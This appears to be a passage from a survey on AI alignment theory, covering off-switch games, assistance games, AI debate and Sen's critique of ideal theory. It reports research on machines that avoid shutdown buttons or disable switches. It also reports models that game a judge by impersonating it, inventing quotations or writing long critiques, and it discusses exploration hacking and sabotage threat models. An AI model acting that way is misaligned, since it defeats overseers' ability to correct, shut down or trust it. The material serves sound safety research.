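Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the human prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases.

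The robot waits because her choice carries information about U, not because it is programmed to obey. If she chose by flipping a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. The result also assumes that the robot is already trying to maximize her utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes as "a difficult open problem".

### When people choose wrongly

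Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e, whatever U is. She allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot should stop waiting for her once e exceeds 0.4.

That threshold is the robot's chance of being wrong. If the robot assigns probability p to +10, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 60% sure will wait for a person who errs less than 40% of the time, one that is 99% sure will wait only if the person errs less than 1% of the time, and one that is certain has no reason to wait for anyone who ever errs.

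Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a gentler kind of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's distribution over U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and its slope π′(U) measures how closely her choices track what is good for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The robot gains from waiting for her decision when it is uncertain and her choices are informative, but loses when she is likely to overrule a sound decision. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the task is clear and the child's judgment is poor.

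### Errors in the machine's model

So far the robot's probabilities have been correct. Suppose a programming mistake makes the robot certain that U is +10, when the true probability is 0.6. It will calculate that acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 − 10e, so it will act, and the human will get 2 on average. With an error rate of 10%, waiting would have given her 5 on average.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show what such mistakes can do. In these games, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The human recommends an action and the machine decides. In 10% of cases, the machine's reward function has a sign error that gives the risky action a value of 2 + 52θ. This is always more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.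 The machine is faulty and θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the expected value is negative whatever strategy the human uses.

Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press after the risky action but before the harm. The button does not help, because the faulty machine expects to gain by carrying on. If programmers hard-code the machine to obey the button, the human can recommend the safe action and press the button if the machine does something else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the machine can avoid the button, the faulty version does. Compensating the machine for the reward it loses by shutting down works only if avoiding the button reduces its reward. If the detour brings even a trivial benefit, the machine takes it and the game is again a losing one.

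Carey's examples use a sign error, but Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble. These failures are consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the machine's model is right. Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where the designers have made a mistake, so a proof that assumes they have made none offers little reassurance.

### A machine that has learned all it can

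The machine waits for the human because it is uncertain, but uncertainty also gives it a reason to learn. Yudkowsky calls the resulting difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. The LessWrong page *updated deference* explains that people might tell a machine to accept shutdown because they know something about its ideal goal that it does not. The machine may do even better by observing people to find out what they know, after which it has no further reason to defer. In the example above, p approaches 1 or 0 as the machine learns, and the advantage of waiting disappears.

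In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. They concede that if there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so that waiting has an expected value of 5. If the robot could learn the sign of U another way, with a 5% error rate, the expected value of doing so would be 5.5.

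A machine that really knows what people want can often ignore the switch without doing harm, though a person may still know facts about the situation that the machine does not. The more serious problem is that a machine learns only by choosing among the hypotheses its designers gave it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but is uncertain what that colour is. If it gives no probability to the hypothesis that people do not want the paperclips, no evidence will change the plan. This returns to Carey's point that full updating is dangerous mainly when the truth is not among the machine's hypotheses, because the machine would then end up certain and wrong, with no incentive left to respect the switch.

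### Private information

In the original game, the human also knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep a rational human. In their main example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

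| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the human can't tell from the question which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and she agrees only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational.

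The assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, they compare a user who can see only the first digit of the version number with one who can see all of it. Seeing the whole number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant, which previously asked about both types of code, now runs one of them without asking. Letting the assistant send more messages can also make it defer less, unless it can report everything it has observed.

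The human gets a higher payoff in all these cases. Garber and colleagues still think designers should care, because a payoff function may leave out part of what people want. Their examples also show that a machine in an assistance game defers only as a means to reward. A designer who thinks people should stay in control even when it makes them worse off has to add that requirement separately.

### Whether people have a utility function

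Every version of the game so far assumes that the human has a utility function and that her choices at least roughly follow it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the machine is uncertain about which utility function she has, but never about whether she has one. Someone choosing between two careers may find neither better without considering them equally good, in which case there is no single utility function for the machine to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) names such incomplete preferences in its title as a requirement for safe AI.

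*The Specification Trap* also points out that a machine infers the reward from behaviour under existing conditions, and its own actions may change those conditions. For instance, a household robot might learn a busy parent's preferences about chores, but these would be poor evidence of how the parent would want to spend the time freed up once the robot did all the chores.

This objection weakens the basic off-switch result less than it weakens the rest of the theory. If the human makes no errors, the result requires only that she can tell whether the proposed action is better or worse than switching the machine off, since she will then choose the better option. Once she can make errors, the machine has to weigh the size of possible gains against the size of possible losses, which requires numerical values for the outcomes. The machine needs these values even more if it is to act on a learned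 reward for years.

### AssistanceZero

The theory also assumes that someone can solve the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of policies is exponentially easier than in cooperative games generally, but it remained far too hard in all but small cases. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier experiments typically used about ten, on small grids.

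Their game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The human and the assistant build a house together, but only the human can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this game. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

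AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that combines a search tree with a neural network and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero must be given the rules and the goal, but here the goal and the human's next action are unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and used those predictions in the search. In tests on new houses, a simulated human working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 placements and removals. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8% and the human needed 158. The assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method.

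The assistant has to practise with a simulated human, and the researchers tried eight models of one. Some chose actions to maximize reward, some imitated recordings of five people, and some combined imitation with planning. The table compares one of each kind with real people. A lower prediction error means the model anticipated people's actions better.

| Simulated human | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
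|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitates and plans | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

Assistants trained with the reward-maximizing models did worst when paired with the full range of simulated humans. This is direct evidence that assuming humans are rational can mislead designers, though that depends on how they use the assumption. In the off-switch proof, it determines a single yes-or-no choice, whereas the Minecraft assistant has to anticipate hundreds of small actions, and real people do not build like optimal planners.

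Sixteen people then tried the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the last of these models. After a practice round, each built the same house four times in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded when they corrected it by removing one or two misplaced blocks, because it then removed others like them.

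The study is small, and it does not include a full RLHF assistant because the researchers thought people would struggle to judge single moves out of context. It also keeps one of the theory's most convenient assumptions, that the person knows θ exactly, because each participant had a complete plan of the house. It does not test the off-switch result, because the assistant had no switch to disable.

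### Work in 2026

Two papers from July 2026 extend the theory. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot can become impossible to correct if it assumes the human is an expert. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and only the human knows which. At a certain point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows one at the side or on top. The robot assumes she acts as an expert working alone would, so it expects a side placement with probability 1 if she wants the first shape and ½ if she wants the second. If the robot initially gives the first shape probability b, it raises this to 2b/(1 + b) after she places a block at the side. Suppose she wants the first shape and b is 0.25. A side placement raises the probability only to 0.4, so the robot goes on to complete the second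 shape. Placing a block on top instead would also lead the robot to favor the second shape. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot stop the robot from completing the wrong shape.

It helps to assume that she chooses her moves as signals, rather than that she is more rational, since the formula already describes perfect rationality. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side means that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for one class of games, a single round of such reasoning reaches an optimal solution. Other researchers worry that this approach makes a robot more sensitive to mistakes about how people behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it makes the robot more responsive to people's actions whether or not its model of them is accurate.

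Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play many rounds and must learn to understand each other. They give efficient algorithms that, over enough rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward from the best fixed pair of policies. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm, so the result still assumes an idealized person, though a different kind.

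For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues sketch an assistance game in which the actions are chat messages and θ is a description of a task. One model plays the user, and a second model, which can see the description, judges whether the assistant has completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to deceive the user, because fooling the user would not fool the judge. But the judge would still be a proxy, and the assistant might learn to exploit its mistakes.

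Related experiments have begun. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulated user affects how well a trained assistant works with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues asked the same question about Minecraft. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant over multi-turn conversations, using the assistant's average rating as the reward. These conversations have the back-and-forth of an assistance game, but the rating measures approval, while an assistance game would reward progress toward the user's actual goal.

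### What designers can use

The off-switch theorem gives designers a reason to keep a machine uncertain about what people want, even when those people make some mistakes. But when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who made a robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted, the robot's value to the customer fell as its incentive to wait grew. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They recommend that designers represent a machine's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

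Following that advice does not guarantee that the switch will work. An accurately calibrated machine will still bypass a person who errs more often than it does, and designers may not notice that a machine is badly calibrated until they need to turn it off. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible, but leaves open how to ensure that the machine has no incentive to get around it.

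## Debate between AI systems: from theorem to experiment

An assistance game starts from a person who knows what she wants, but people also ask AI systems for things they cannot evaluate, such as a proof in an unfamiliar field or a program too long to read. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue over such an answer in front of a human judge, and supported the idea with a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power. When people tried the method, they found a way for the dishonest debater to win that works because real debaters have limited computing power. Theorists have been revising the rules of debate since.

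### How a debate works

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each give an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. During training, the winner gains what the loser loses. After training, users can get an answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge favours Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than a full list of each place's advantages, but if both debaters are strong, the outcome is evidence of how the other lines would have ended.

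The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program to find out how much a debate could settle in principle. The program runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. On its own, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If one AI system proposes solutions, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check once found, as with a sudoku.

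Two debaters can help the judge answer much harder questions. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially many steps. Every question in PSPACE is equivalent to asking whether Alice can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, until the judge finally says yes, that is, whether Alice can win a debate. So for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

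Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can reduce a long calculation to one disputed step. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob says which, and Alice has to split that half in turn.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
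|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime, but the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has done four additions and checked one number instead of sixteen. Doubling the range adds one row to the table, so a debate about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 rows, even though the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers. If Alice had told the truth at the start, every challenge by Bob would have ended at a true claim.

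Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In their version, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation is a logic circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

### What the theorem assumes

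The theorem relies on three idealizing assumptions:

- Both debaters play optimally.
- The judge never makes a mistake about the single step that remains at the end.
- An honest debater can find the winning argument at a reasonable cost.

The last assumption is easy to meet in the theorem, where the debaters have unlimited computing power, but hard to meet in practice. To challenge the correct half, Bob must know how many primes it contains, and for large enough numbers no real computer could count them. The extra computing power here goes to the systems in training, rather than to the designer as in the relaxation argument for unbounded analysis, and the honest debater needs it as much as the dishonest one.

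Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only", and ran a small experiment in which the debaters played almost optimally but the judge was fallible. The judge, an image classifier, had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%, but only to 59.7% if the liar did not have to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance. The debaters chose their pixels by extensive search and could not misreport them, so this game is much closer to the theorem than a conversation would be.

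Irving and colleagues were less sure about human judges, who tend to accept a weak argument if they already believe its conclusion. In theory, once a judge is good enough, only the debaters' ability limits what a debate can settle. They did not know whether people are good enough.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described trials in which people played both the debaters and the judge, mostly with physics questions. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, or made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for these tricks. To counter ambiguity, for example, the opponent may question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it cannot adjust the statement's meaning to suit.

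They found no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can find, though both know there must be one because the conclusion is false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Known tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, so an honest debater can prove that RSA-2048 is not prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore has none. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step of the honest proof must be wrong, but that it is hard to say which. If the judge examines a few steps of each argument, those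 steps will almost certainly all be correct.

Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge could probably learn to distrust this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to recognize. A debater defending a false answer picks a related claim with about an even chance of being true, argues for it, and repeats this many times. Some of these claims will be false, and the debater can use them to support almost anything. The honest arguments were also long, and a single error could ruin them. In one, the two sides' probabilities for the final claims were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, and Barnes and Christiano thought a judge would often need to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

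Researchers already knew that optimal play could be too hard to compute. The trials showed that this problem was common, since Barnes and Christiano could apparently construct such an argument for every physics question they studied. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion could be false only if it contained many errors.

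### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In their protocols, the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent whose computing power is unlimited. The number of questions the human must answer stays the same however long the reasoning is. If a language model drafted a legal contract, for example, a person would need to judge only a few sentences of it.

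This result requires a new assumption, that the debaters can write out a complete argument in steps a person could check, even if nobody checks most of them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* calls this a key limitation, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it matters. An AI system may reach an answer through short reasoning that only another AI system could follow, while the version a person could check is far too long to write out. Designers would then want a debate that explores only part of the long version, which would bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

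### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only gives each subclaim a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and Alice earns more the further off Bob was.

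Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can only guess which one is false, so she probably picks a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. An obfuscated argument therefore gains Alice very little. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's gains low on average, using not much more computation than she does.

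An honest Alice can win, assuming that she can answer every subclaim in the argument and that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 support it, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 support it, one error is enough and ρ is 50. An honest Alice may lose when her argument is that fragile. The protocol then fails to accept a true claim, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing. The method therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe.

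The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which a revised version corrected in July 2026. In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that anyone can calculate from the structure of the argument. If Alice claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug when the majority do not, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a random choice among them will find a false one at least a quarter of the time.

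The savings grow with the depth of the argument. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the full argument has 970,299 end points, but Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one, and about 190 repetitions raise this to 95%. The new protocol also has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, where Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's and the guarantee is an average over many questions. Li and colleagues prove that in the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best policy on every individual question, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment is the answers people give, so going further will require assumptions about how people judge.

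### Experiments on judges

Two groups ran influential experiments with language models in 2024. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see and found that debate helped. Kenton and colleagues let the judge see everything and found weaker benefits or none. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the earlier gains came from the debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from the judge reasoning better. Like Khan and colleagues' experiments, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) kept the text from the judge.

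Most of these studies compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse under consultancy when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. That requirement can make debate look better than it is, since an ordinary assistant argues for the answer it thinks is right. Elasky and colleagues therefore let their models choose what to defend. The judge saw the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle, and decided whether a stronger model's answer was correct.

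Adding a critic raised the judge's score over consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. It made no significant difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique.

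*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 human participants across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects, each defending one of two statements in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy did not help. When groups of judges decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

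These are real improvements, but guessing between two statements would be right half the time. The theorem assumes a judge who is always right about the final step. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related topic that the debate had not covered, and the gain there was not statistically significant. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

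### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train AI systems, so the more direct test is what the debaters learn. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that decided the rewards. They knew the right answers but did not use them in training, so they could measure when the model was fooling the judge.

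Without a critic, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and it held up for much longer with a critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The later stability matters more than the small difference at the peak, because developers who lack the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

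The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer solved this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers made the judge weaker still, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply improved the results. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. So refuting a lie is not reliably easier than telling one when the judge is weak and the critic can also lie.

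Neither experiment with AI judges tests the mechanism behind the theorem very well. In the theorem, a long debate narrows a dispute to one easy step. Elasky and colleagues got their gains from a single critique. In the mathematics experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and even after finding a faulty step, it might have to solve the problem to do so.

### The safety case

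Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true for debate to make a real system safe. Most of the group worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. The system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The company uses the research paper only if it passes a series of debates, and keeps training the system by debate throughout.

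The argument has four main claims. By late 2026, the work described above had produced some evidence for two of them.

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies | Partial: in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, play roughly settled down about 40% of the way through training, though not necessarily at the best strategies |
| Debaters who play their best strategies are nearly always correct | Proofs for stable arguments, and mixed results on whether judges are good enough |
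| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | None from these experiments, which did not follow systems in use |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | None from these experiments; it depends on the company's security and on what the system can do |

The first claim would fail if the system engaged in *exploration hacking*, avoiding certain successful strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out and called it a major gap. Kenton and colleagues ran a related but milder test by instructing the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was similar to normal. A model that had learned to mislead its trainers might be harder to correct.

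The training objective also matters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that a debater who replies to proposals may face a series of questions on which no reply could change the verdict. If designers judge the debater by its worst-case losses, every strategy therefore scores the same, and the score can't guide training. They can get better guarantees by measuring *regret*, which is how much worse the debater did than it could have done on the same questions.

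For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process in which people judge the end point of every possible line of argument and reply. They hypothesize that this process would give true answers, and they want debate to give the same answers with much less work. But the full process could also go wrong. A debater might use a word in different senses in two subclaims, and a judge who saw only one of them would not notice. Some truths, such as which research project will work, may also have no step-by-step proof, even if an experienced researcher can sense them.

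Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument this way, but their sketch shows how a theorem about impossible debaters can guide practical work. Researchers can test the theorem's assumptions, and when one fails, they know which part of the argument to repair. The 2020 trials tested the assumption that honest arguments are feasible to make, and later protocols replaced it with narrower assumptions about writing arguments out and about their stability. Researchers could now collect real arguments and measure how stable they are.

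The list was incomplete, because no theorem predicted that a judge would favour long critiques. The proofs also do not specify how far a real judge may fall short of the ideal one. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but training can teach debaters to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues leave open how low the rate of systematic error would have to be.

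## Whether ranking imperfect systems requires a perfect standard

Theorists make false assumptions, such as unlimited computing power, error-free people and optimal debaters, to reach a result. A description of a perfectly aligned system is itself the result. Sen doubted that Rawls's description of a perfectly just society would help people choose between imperfect ones, and the same doubt applies here. Developers have to choose between flawed models, such as last month's and this month's, and an ideal is useful as a benchmark only if it helps them judge which is better.

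### Sen's paintings and mountains

Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that identifying the perfectly just society is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing between policies or institutions.

It is not sufficient because the best option does not fix the order of the rest. Suppose everyone agreed that the Mona Lisa is the ideal picture. A buyer choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí would be no further on. The buyer could try to rank the two by how close they come to the Mona Lisa, but they differ from it in several respects, and someone would first have to decide how much each respect matters. Closeness can also mislead. A person who prefers red wine to white may like a mixture of the two least of all, though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is. (Economists study this difficulty as the problem of the second best.)

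Stemplowska (2014), in *Sen's Modest Justice*, defends theories of perfect justice but accepts this point and gives a political example. Even if perfect justice requires a global state, that does not settle whether Brazil or Slovakia should get a seat on the UN Security Council. We would also need to know which country would do more to bring about a global state, and whether reaching it quickly matters more than everything else.

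Sen uses mountains to illustrate why the ideal is not necessary. Someone who wants to know whether Kilimanjaro or Mount McKinley is taller gains nothing from learning that Everest is taller than both. In a 2008 lecture with the same title as the book, Sen compares the United States as it then was, with more than 40 million people lacking medical insurance, to a United States where everyone had insurance and nothing else had changed. The second is plainly better, though neither is perfectly just. A theory that only sorts societies into "just" and "not just" would label both "not just".

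La Vie des idées (2010) reports the mountain example along with a natural reply, that height is a simple standard everyone knows, whereas people disagree about what makes a society more just. That difference is real, but it does not by itself show that comparison requires knowing the perfect case. A surveyor has to know what height is to compare two mountains, but does not have to know which mountain is the highest. Comparison therefore requires a standard, but whether anyone can state the standard for justice, or for alignment, without describing the perfect case is a separate question.

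Sen also doubts that there is only one perfect case. In his example, three children quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each child has an impartial reason for getting the flute, and Sen thinks that no argument shows which reason must always take priority. Yet all three reasons would count against giving it to a fourth child who cannot play, owns a roomful of toys and had no part in making it. So people with different ideals can still agree on many rankings.

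### Three kinds of priority

Some rankings really do depend on an ideal. In a contest to copy the Mona Lisa, the better entry is the one that differs less from the original, and a judge who has never seen the original cannot pick a winner. The philosopher Jacob Barrett says that such contests have an "ideal deviation" structure, and Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, applies Barrett's analysis to AI. For justice, the principle would be:

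x is more just than y if and only if x departs less from ideal justice than y does.

The version for alignment replaces the two societies with two AI systems and ideal justice with the perfectly aligned system. If the principle were true, the ideal might come first in any of three ways:

- *Epistemic priority*: nobody can tell which of two options is better without knowing the ideal.
- *Explanatory priority*: what makes one option better than another is that it departs less from the ideal.
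- *Methodological priority*: theorists should work out the ideal first and the rankings afterwards.

Sen's examples refute epistemic priority, but Rawls never claimed it. He treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any account of perfect justice has to fit, and he expected to revise general principles and particular judgments in light of each other. Explanatory priority is harder to refute with examples, because people can often make a comparison correctly without knowing what explains it. They could tell hot water from cold long before physicists knew what heat was. If distance from the ideal did explain why one society is more just than another, theorists would have a good reason to study the ideal first, at least for hard cases that people's intuitions can't settle.

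### The redundancy objection

Critics reply that even where a theorist can rank options by their distance from an ideal, she doesn't need the ideal to rank them. To choose an ideal, she presumably compares several candidates by how well they realize freedom, equality and whatever else matters, and picks the best. She can use the same values to compare two imperfect societies directly.

The same thing happens when she measures distance. Suppose the ideal society contains no oppression, and the more just of two societies is the one whose level of oppression is closer to zero. To apply this principle, she has to work out how different kinds of oppression add up to an overall level. If the levels are 3 and 5, their distances from zero are also 3 and 5, so she could have ranked the societies the same way by saying that less oppression is better.

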